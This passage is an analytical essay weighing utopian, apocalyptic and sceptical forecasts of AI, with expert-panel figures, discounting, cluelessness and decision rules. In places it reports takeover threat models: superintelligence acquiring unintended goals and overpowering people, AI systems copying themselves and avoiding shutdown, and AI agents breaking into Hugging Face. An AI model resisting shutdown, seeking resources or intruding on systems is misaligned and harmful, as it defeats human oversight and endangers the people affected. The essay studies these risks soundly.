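Many people stand to gain or lose from forecasts, because forecasts influence investment and laws. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that utopian and apocalyptic talk together attract investment, since both present AI as enormously powerful. A *Nature* editorial, which Price criticises, similarly claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

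Sceptics have interests too. Price notes that people who would lose money or influence because of a safety warning have a reason to discredit whoever gives it. A company that sells today's AI may prefer that nobody discusses a pause, and researchers who study present harms compete for grants with those who study extinction. Some forecasters have also staked their reputations on a date, or on there being no singularity.

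A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but not evidence that it is false. An executive who calls AI dangerous may be advertising its power or inviting regulation that will hurt the company, so guessing at motives does little to settle whether the claim is true.

Looking at who controls the evidence helps more. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This arrangement made the score harder for outsiders to check, though it does not show that the score was wrong. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

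## Whether utopian, apocalyptic and sceptical futures deserve equal belief

Giving each future an equal chance produces different probabilities of a singularity depending on how one sorts the futures. Utopia and apocalypse both require a singularity, so giving utopian, apocalyptic and sceptical futures a third each makes a singularity 67% likely. Fisher and Severini sort futures by comparing the growth of new ideas with the growth of the bottlenecks that slow them. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates, and if both grow at the same rate, progress is steady. A singularity follows only if ideas grow faster, so equal shares among these three possibilities make it 33% likely. Having no idea which future is coming cannot justify both figures, so anyone who wants a credence has to look at the arguments.

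### The case for utopia

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a detailed case for a utopian future in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes that "powerful AI" will exist, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrives.

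Amodei rejects the idea that such AI would transform the world within days, because cells grow and experiments run at their own pace. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. For each task, he asks what besides intelligence is in short supply, since more pilots don't help an air force with no spare planes.

Amodei thinks that biology is held back mainly by a shortage of talent. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make many of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to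 ten.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. We now know which curiosity was worth pursuing, but a biologist in 1990 had thousands to choose from, and perhaps only slow experiments could have identified it. Amodei also expects lifespans to double to 150 years, noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But medicine cannot repeat much of that gain because, as he admits, it came from preventing deaths in childhood.

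He is less sure that the benefits would spread. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Income there is about $2,000 and would grow to $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's present level would take about a decade even in this scenario. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

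Amodei's later writing stresses the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning about imminent risks. Amodei wrote in it that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In 2024 he had said that it could come as early as 2026. Amodei's utopia therefore describes what people could gain if they handle the risks well, and he gives no probability that they will.

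### The case for catastrophe

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing goals into it, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will pursue outside training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes yet produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception.

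They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would have little use for people and would divert the matter and energy that people need. They predict that it would win without claiming to know how, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They also think that people would get only one attempt, as with a space probe that engineers cannot reach after launch.

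The comparison with evolution is good evidence that training can miss its target, but weaker evidence that it must, because developers can inspect their results and abandon dangerous lines of work, if imperfectly, and evolution could not. Christiano's view that each existing method of control is at least as likely to fail as to work is alarming, but it is far from a claim that failure is certain. Suppose developers use three methods, each with a 50% chance of failing. All three fail one time in eight if the failures are independent, but half the time if a single cause would make them all fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a shared cause, namely that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems.

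The last step, from failed control to human extinction, also needs its own support. An AI whose goals were partly right might leave people alive but powerless, or comfortable but unable to choose their own future.

### The case for normality

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, because both changed a great deal while people stayed in control.

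Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products, which is slower, and from changing how people do their jobs, which is slower still. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections. They expect audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep it under control.

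Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this view in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey published by Anthropic. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. This may mean that most workplaces have not yet learned to use AI well, although Anthropic's staff may simply have more work that suits it.

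The sceptical case is weakest for AI laboratories' own use of AI. Slow change in hospitals and factories can delay the economic effects of AI by decades, but an intelligence explosion could begin once a few companies used AI for their own research, and they have strong reasons to do so quickly. In a joint article with forecasters from the AI Futures Project in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI with the full range of human abilities would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. Much of their dispute with believers is therefore about whether such AI will arrive soon.

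| Future | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Powerful AI arrives and people control it. Research mainly lacks talent. The benefits spread, and governments do not use AI to oppress people. | Years of expert-level AI research with no more medical breakthroughs than before, or cures that few people can get |
| Apocalyptic | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. It acquires goals nobody intended and can overpower everyone. People get no second attempt. | Ways to read and correct an AI's goals that keep working as systems become stronger |
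| Sceptical | AI spreads slowly or does little to speed up its own development. Trained people stay close to the best possible performance at important tasks. Ordinary controls work. | Laboratories that progress many times faster because of AI researchers, or AI that clearly beats expert teams at forecasting elections |

Rapid progress in AI is evidence against the sceptical future, but it does not show whether utopia or catastrophe is more likely. The apocalyptic future is the hardest to refute because Yudkowsky and Soares fear systems too powerful to test safely. Researchers can still see whether their control over AI systems gets better or worse as those systems improve.

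### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on people who expect a transformation, who must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history will keep following its long-run pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They say anyone who calls the transformation inevitable must be certain of all three. They also argue for strictness because belief in an inevitable transformation encourages companies and governments to race towards it.

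The demand is fair to someone like Vinge, who said that a singularity will happen if it can. It is too strict for someone who gives a singularity a 20% chance. Believers in an intelligence explosion also need not assume that any historical pattern continues. The danger of a race is a reason to make predictions carefully, but it does not make them less likely to be true.

People often react to a claim by calling it "too wild" to believe. Karnofsky suggests that this usually happens because some simple way of looking at the claim makes it seem very unlikely. How much evidence a claim needs depends on how likely it was to begin with. For example, most founders who expect their company to become the next Google are wrong, so a new founder needs strong evidence to expect the same.

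Karnofsky gives at least a 15% chance that this century is the most important in human history. As a starting point, if humanity's past and future together last 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, any given century has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He favours the upper end of this range, partly because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

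Another starting point is the record of attempts to build AI. The simplest rule for an event that has not happened in N years, if we know nothing else about it, gives the chance that it will happen in the next m years as

m / (N + m + 1)

By 2021 people had been trying to build AI for 65 years, so the chance of success by 2036 would be 15/81, or about 19%. Karnofsky cites a more careful report that also uses the growth of investment, and it puts the chance of AI as capable as people at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He himself puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds.

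Converting the probabilities to odds lets us compare these burdens. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a two-thirds chance is odds of 2 to 1.

| Claim | Starting chance | Karnofsky's estimate | How strongly the evidence must favour the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 to 1 |
| This century is the most important | 0.1% | 15% | About 180 to 1 |

Evidence of 8 to 1 is fairly ordinary, but evidence of 180 to 1 is much harder to find, so Karnofsky has answered the objection better for the arrival of AI than for its importance to the whole of history. The rule based on past attempts is also weak, because it would give the same 19% chance of success to people who had spent 65 years trying to talk to the dead. It contains no information about whether the goal is possible, and for AI that information has to come from arguments such as Chalmers's.

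Karnofsky also warns against habits of thought that would lead people in the most important century to conclude that it was an ordinary one. The warning is good, but a habit that lets people in every century think theirs is the most important is no better. The further a claim is from a reasonable starting point, the more evidence it should need, whoever makes it. Someone who gives a singularity less than a 1% chance this century has also moved far from a starting point of 20%, and needs evidence that favours their view by about 25 to 1.

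### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is a group of similar cases that a forecaster uses to make a starting estimate. People who argue about the singularity usually choose one of three classes, and each supports a different conclusion.

If AI predictions belong with failed prophecies, the chance of a transformation is close to zero, since the world has outlived every date on which someone expected it to end. But this record is weak evidence against extinction, because anyone alive to check will find that every prophecy of human extinction has failed. It is better evidence against promises of paradise, which people could have lived to confirm. The history of AI predictions is also less embarrassing than critics suggest. According to a review that Karnofsky cites, expectations of human-level AI were highest from 1956 to 1973. In the boom of the early 1980s, people mostly hoped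 for useful specialised programs.

If AI belongs in the same class as steam, electricity and computers, it will probably change the economy over several decades without escaping human control. This class contains many well-documented cases, but none of those technologies could do research or make plans.

If AI resembles the arrival of humans, the outlook is much worse. People are not stronger than most large animals, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. The forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* draws this comparison and says that when a powerful group meets a weaker one, disaster for the weaker group is the default. But only one species has come to dominate the planet, and gorillas did not design or train the first humans and had no way to switch them off.

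Averaging the reference classes does not remove the problem, because the result depends almost entirely on how much weight each class gets, and history does not determine the weights. Suppose the chance that humanity loses control is 0.1% judging by past technologies and 50% judging by the arrival of humans. Someone who gives the human comparison a weight of 10% gets an average of about 5%, and someone who gives it 1% gets 0.6%.

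Asking why each class turned out as it did is more useful than arguing about which class AI "really" belongs to. Humans gained power because they could plan, learn from one another and invent tools. If AI systems come to do these things better than people while remaining easy to stop, they will resemble humans in one respect and electricity in the other. Researchers can study both whether AI systems surpass people in these abilities and whether they remain easy to stop.

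### The likeness to religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared predictions about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, like the prophets, held that the present world is deeply unsatisfactory, that a perfect one will soon replace it, and that people will live there in new and better bodies. In Kurzweil's version, technology brings this about instead of God. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and they list several other critics who call his reasoning religious.

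Some believers in AI's promise also dislike this tone. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei criticises company leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

The likeness helps to explain why the idea attracts people. The idea offers escape from death and a purpose in history, and it can survive a failed prediction of its date, as many religious movements have. If these attractions would lead many people to believe in a singularity whether or not one was coming, the number of believers is poor evidence that one is.

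The resemblance between religious stories and utopian or apocalyptic predictions about AI does not show that the predictions are wrong. Many traditions describe fire falling from the sky, and astronomers still have good reason to track asteroids. Whether AI can improve itself depends on algorithms and chips, which religious stories do not affect. Scepticism also has a religious precedent, in Ecclesiastes ("there is no new thing under the sun"), and this does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

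### Hope, fear and the comfort of normality

Hope makes people accept weak evidence for a future they want, such as a cure for ageing in their lifetime. Fear can also make them accept weak evidence, because vivid dangers come easily to mind. Expecting life to go on as before is comfortable too, since it lets people keep their plans and careers. Others rarely notice this bias because it sounds like caution.

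In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Both answers can be reasonable, since a system that makes discoveries in chemistry may be unable to repair a roof. People may also find it easier to imagine change in someone else's job. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the Nobel-level discovery and more than half expected AI to do 80% of their work. The staff see new systems early, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company, and the staff profit if it succeeds.

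Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, but AI experts had too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took between six and 18. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, found that his own numbers were also too low. These errors are a good reason to distrust the feeling that AI's capabilities will change little, but they provide no comparable evidence about whether the changes will be good.

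### What a panel of experts expects

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes it as a way to map the full range of views behind "clashing narratives" about AI. Sarma and colleagues think questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

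In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. It used Nate Silver's scale, which compares technologies by their importance. The table gives the average probabilities.

| Level of impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
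| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | About 30% | About 35% |

Only level 10 clearly amounts to a singularity, and levels up to 8 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a normal technology. On that reading, experts give the sceptical future a probability of about 65% until 2040, a singularity 11%, and something in between 24%. The sceptical future is therefore the most likely over that period, but an 11% chance of a change as large as the rise of humans is too high to ignore.

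Average forecasts had risen since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The scale measures how large AI's effects are, not whether they are good or bad. When the institute asked about the next twenty years in the United States, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

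A later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about catastrophe, defined as an event in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress is rapid until 2030, and 2% if it is slow. The 10% estimate is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from superintelligence. Experts still see some risk in a sceptical future, where progress is slow.

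These answers deserve the same caution as other expert surveys, and wording caused trouble here too. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of an early question that had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement. Answers to such a question are easy to misread as probabilities. Everyone could expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario without anyone giving that scenario a 30% chance.

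### Why sceptics and worried experts stay apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports that neither the worried group nor the sceptical group moved much towards the other after long discussion. The 22 participants had looked for questions that would change their minds.

One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two sides' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were twenty percentage points apart, and the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about one point on average. The two sides would therefore still disagree strongly after seeing some of the most relevant evidence this decade is likely to offer.

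The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median answer was 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Many of the sceptics evidently think AI could do severe harm, but doubt that the harm will come this century or that it will take the form of a takeover. The sample was only 22 people, and nobody has practice at forecasting a thousand years ahead, but the result suggests that the sceptical and pessimistic views are less opposed than they sound.

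### Mixed, uneven and slowly worsening futures

Many plausible futures fit none of the three labels. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work and the economy grows by 15% a year, a rate most utopians would welcome. But unemployment among people who do such work is nearly 20%, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. At that share, the economy would have to grow by a third for workers' total income to return to its earlier level. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

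AI could also improve some parts of life and worsen others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress raises life expectancy by ten years, a large gain but much smaller than Amodei's doubling. In the spring survey, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, although most expected it to make them better at solving problems.

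Other futures get worse without any single disaster. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects that, if progress is rapid, reported losses from cybercrime in the United States will rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031. The same experts give a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. People living through such a decline might never agree on when it became a catastrophe, and a government that prepared only for utopia and extinction would overlook it.

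A singularity could also come late because people chose to wait. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future that they recommend but do not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Until 2040, a sceptic in that future could say that no singularity had occurred, and a believer could answer that only a deliberate decision had prevented one.

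## Weighing near-term against distant scenarios

Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or not until the 2050s has to decide which possibility to prepare for. People give four reasons for paying less attention to the later one: it is less certain, we can do less about it, we have time to learn more before it comes, and the welfare of people who live later supposedly counts for less.

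### Certainty, influence and time to learn

Uncertainty is a sound reason to give distant scenarios less weight, but people often misapply it. A distant event can be likely even if its date is hard to predict. The chance of superintelligence by 2060 cannot be lower than the chance by 2030, because arrival by 2030 also counts as arrival by 2060. The details do become less certain further ahead, so a law written today for the AI of the 2050s may regulate machines that nobody ever builds. A forecaster who has already given a scenario a low probability because it is speculative would be wrong to discount it again for the same reason.

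Having little influence over a distant scenario is also a sound reason to give it less weight. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Even if Mars fills up one day, there is little anyone can usefully do about it now. But early action sometimes has more effect, because a technology is easier to change before people depend on it. Influence therefore needs to be estimated separately from the scenario's probability.

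Postponing work that can safely wait gives developers time to learn more before they start. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to develop. If superintelligence is thirty years away, developers can spend up to twenty years learning first. If it might be only twelve years away, they can safely wait only two. If it is five years away, the safeguard will be late even if they start today.

### Discounting later welfare

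Economists usually give future benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in t years has a weight of

1 / 1.03^t

which is about 0.86 after 5 years, 0.23 after 50 and 0.05 after 100.

Discounting future money often makes sense. If investments earn 3% a year, $23 today will grow to about $100 in fifty years. People may also be richer by then, so an extra dollar would help them less. But neither reason applies to welfare itself, since a broken leg will hurt as much in 2076 as it does now.

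Many philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that the practice is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, 2025). Discounting also has absurd results over long periods. A rate of 3% a year implies that someone in 1526 should have cared more about one neighbour's life than about the lives of two million people in 2026.

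A defender could reasonably argue that we have special duties to people alive today, as parents have to their own children. Those duties would justify giving extra weight to everyone now living, but not a yearly discount, because they give no reason to favour people born in 100 years over people born in 500. The claim that later welfare counts for less is therefore the weakest of the four reasons.

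### Weighting by influence

A simple way to compare scenarios is to multiply the probability of each by the chance that one's own effort would decide how it turns out. Suppose a research group gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving in five to thirty years. It thinks its work has a 2% chance of deciding the outcome in the near scenario and a 1% chance in the distant one. The products are

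0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004

0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005

The distant scenario is 2.5 times as likely, but it matters only 1.25 times as much to this group. Small changes to the inputs can change which scenario matters more.

| Change | Near | Distant | Which matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.005 | Distant |
| Near chance 30%, distant chance 40% | 0.006 | 0.004 | Near |
| 3% influence on the near scenario | 0.006 | 0.005 | Near |
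| 0.5% influence on the near scenario | 0.001 | 0.005 | Distant |
| Welfare discounted at 3% a year | 0.0037 | 0.0030 | Near |

The last row assumes that superintelligence arrives in the middle of each period, after 2.5 or 17.5 years. Here the discount alone reverses the order, so the ranking depends on a doubtful ethical assumption. If the total chance stays at 70%, the near scenario matters more once its chance exceeds about 23%. Forecasters disagree by far more than three percentage points, so the calculation cannot reliably show which scenario should come first. It does show that a lower probability is not enough reason to neglect a scenario.

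The influence figures also differ from person to person. An engineer who already tests the leading models may have the most influence if superintelligence comes soon. A student who will finish training in six years would have almost none in that case and should prepare for a later arrival, even if the student and the engineer agree on every forecast.

The calculation assumes that the group's work can only help. If its research also has a 1.5% chance of turning a good outcome into a bad one in the near scenario, perhaps by making AI more capable, its net influence there falls from 2% to 0.5%. If the chance of harm is above 2%, the group would do better to stop, but it may be unable to tell whether the chance is that high.

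### Not knowing whether an act helps or harms

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates this problem with a small act, helping an old lady across the road. This delays other travellers by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so different people are born, with different lives and descendants. The difference these people make will almost certainly exceed the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can foresee whether it will be good or bad.

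The total effect of many random changes tends to grow, so we should not expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. For example, if you take a step forwards or backwards at the toss of a coin, you will on average be about 8 steps from your starting point after 100 tosses, and about 80 after 10,000.

Greaves's better answer is that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. The two stories deserve equal credence, so they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

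Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when there are good reasons to expect an act's unforeseen effects to be better than the alternative's, good reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving away bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that a larger population is good and reasonable arguments that it is bad. The effects of that change, whether good or bad, could outweigh the direct benefit.

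Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. A donor chooses between bednets, worth 10 to a child, and granting a sick child's wish, worth 1. The future is worth 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. The wish then has an expected value of 6, and the nets have an expected value between −60 and 15. The nets are better only if the chance of running out is below 36% when the donor pays for them, and the donor has no idea whether it is.

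One reply is to set aside, or "bracket", the effects we are clueless about. The donor then compares 10 with 1 and chooses the nets. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term. They admit that it can rank three options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, but they propose a way to stop this from leading people to give up value for nothing.

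Another reply is to let preferences come in degrees. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports on a competition for replies to the cluelessness problem, which drew 76 essays. In one of the winning essays, Magnus Vinding proposes comparing the midpoints of the ranges. The midpoint for the nets is −22.5, well below the wish's 6, so this method favours the wish, whereas bracketing favours the nets. But if the donor lowers the top of the range from 80% to 40%, the midpoint for the nets rises to 7.5, and the method favours them instead. Jesse Clifton, a judge and co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, objects that the limits of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

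Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, gives a more practical answer, which is to investigate the side effects. The charity evaluator GiveWell has studied whether giving away bednets makes mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, harms local sellers, treats communities unequally or draws skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Effects that depend on a long string of coincidences, such as a rescued child growing up to be a brutal military leader, are cases of simple cluelessness and can be ignored.

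Greaves has suggested instead aiming at the distant future from the start, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem. Reducing stocks of nuclear weapons could make a first strike more tempting. Trying to build advanced AI before less careful rivals do could mean it arrives before anyone knows how to control it. Because there is no record of past singularities, donors cannot check past results as they can for a bednet charity.

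This is a good reason to prefer actions whose effects show up soon enough for people to correct mistakes. It doesn't justify doing nothing, which also has unknown effects. Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes, because people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most still manage to decide.

### How distance changes the picture

Distance in time also affects how people imagine events. In experiments published in 1998, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked people to think about doing ordinary activities either very soon or much later. People tended to describe the distant activities by their purpose and the near ones by the practical steps. For example, they might describe moving house next year as "starting a new life" and moving tomorrow as "packing boxes". When choosing between tasks, people gave more weight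 to a task's appeal if it was far off and to its difficulty if it was close.

If the same is true of technology, people will judge a distant singularity mainly by whether they like the idea. They will picture the end of disease or humanity and overlook the power stations, clinical trials and court cases along the way. When forecasts bring the date closer, people will think of these practical obstacles, and the singularity may seem less believable just as the evidence for it gets stronger. The experiments covered everyday activities at most about a year away, so applying their findings to the singularity is only a plausible extension.

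A useful precaution is to describe near and distant scenarios in equal detail before comparing them. Someone who expects cures in 2055 should say who will run the trials, just as they would if they expected cures in 2028.

### Present harms and long-term risks

Researchers in AI ethics have argued about near and distant dangers for more than a decade. Some concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and others on systems far more capable than today's. In 2016 the AI scholar Kate Crawford called worries about superintelligence a distraction from AI's real problems, while some people on the other side thought the dangers of superintelligence were far greater than any present harm.

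Prunkl and Whittlestone found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. Combining just the first two gives four kinds of problem.

| | Immediate effects | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | A hiring program unfairly rejects an applicant | People permanently stop expecting privacy |
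| Much more advanced AI | Millions of office workers lose their jobs within a year | A small group gains power that nobody can take back |

The usual labels cover the top left and bottom right of the table, so researchers can easily neglect the other two cells. The labels also lead people to misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem already.

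The dispute is partly about values, such as whether to put the worst-off people first, but much of it is about facts, above all the speed of progress. If AI improves slowly, society has time to deal with today's problems first, but if it improves fast, preparation cannot wait. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change have a stronger claim on donors' money.

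### When the distant scenario comes close

In November 2026 several serious forecasters, including Christiano in his takeover warning, put superintelligence, or AI that could soon lead to it, only a few years away. Lifland and colleagues, whose new forecast pointed to 2027, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

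With dates this near, most arguments for giving the risk less weight because it is distant fail. A 3% annual discount rate still leaves 94% of the weight after two years. Most of the people at risk are alive today, so someone who cares only about present people has as much reason to worry as someone who cares about future generations. Sceptics cannot argue that superintelligence is a problem for another century, but they can still argue that it is unlikely or that nobody knows how to make it safer.

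There are good reasons to doubt the dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that METR's report on Anthropic, which prompted much of the change, covers only the automation of AI research. An AI could become superhuman at that and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. The report gives people who already expected this bottleneck no reason to change their minds about it. This is a strong objection to treating the report as direct evidence of superintelligence in 2027, but a much weaker reason to delay preparing, because faster AI research could also help remove the bottleneck.

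Shorter timelines have two opposite effects on the research group's calculation. Suppose the group raises its estimate of the chance of arrival within five years from 20% to 50% and lowers its estimate for a later arrival to 20%. If its influence stays the same, the near scenario now matters five times as much as the distant one (0.010 against 0.002). But the group may also have less time to achieve anything. If its influence on the near scenario drops below 0.4%, the distant one matters more again, even though it is much less likely. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, events may overtake much of the slow work of preparing institutions.

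Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when progress takes longer. By this standard, it would be a mistake for a government to postpone all its AI rules until 2032 or for a charity to spend all its savings in 2027.

Present harms matter just as much even if a larger danger may be near, but the two are now harder to separate. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the break-in harmed the company and gave researchers evidence about how well people can control such systems.

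## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown

Governments have to decide how fast to let AI develop before anyone can agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and some of them need no probabilities. But two rules applied to the same facts can lead to opposite policies.

Suppose a government can let companies develop AI at full speed, require safeguards that slow them down, or make them stop. The table uses invented numbers to show how good or bad each policy would be in three futures.

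| Policy | Apocalyptic | Utopian | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | −100 | 100 | 10 |
| Safeguards | −40 | 80 | 5 |
| Halt | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Each column describes a possible situation, and the government does not know which one it is in. In the apocalyptic column, superintelligence is feasible and very hard to control, so full speed ends in catastrophe and safeguards prevent only part of the harm. In the utopian column, it is feasible and easy to control, so a halt gives up an enormous gain. In the sceptical column, AI remains an ordinary technology and the choice of policy matters little.

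In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain that almost everyone agrees a decision-maker should first discard any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. This eliminates none of the policies here, because each one beats each of the others in at least one future. They say no rule for choosing among the remaining options is best overall, and people can only look for reasonable ones.

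### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The worst outcomes in the table are −100 for full speed, −40 for safeguards and −10 for a halt, so a government that follows maximin halts development. It would still halt development if the utopian payoff of full speed were a million instead of 100, because only the worst outcomes count under maximin.

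Leonard Savage, another statistician, found this too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret in 1951. The regret of a policy in a given future is

value of the best policy in that future − value of the chosen policy

In the utopian future, for example, full speed is worth 100 and a halt is worth 0, so a government that halted would have a regret of 100. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

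| Policy | Apocalyptic | Utopian | Sceptical | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Safeguards | 30 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Halt | 0 | 100 | 15 | 100 |

Safeguards do best under minimax regret, by a wide margin. A halt, the best policy under maximin, does worst because minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss.

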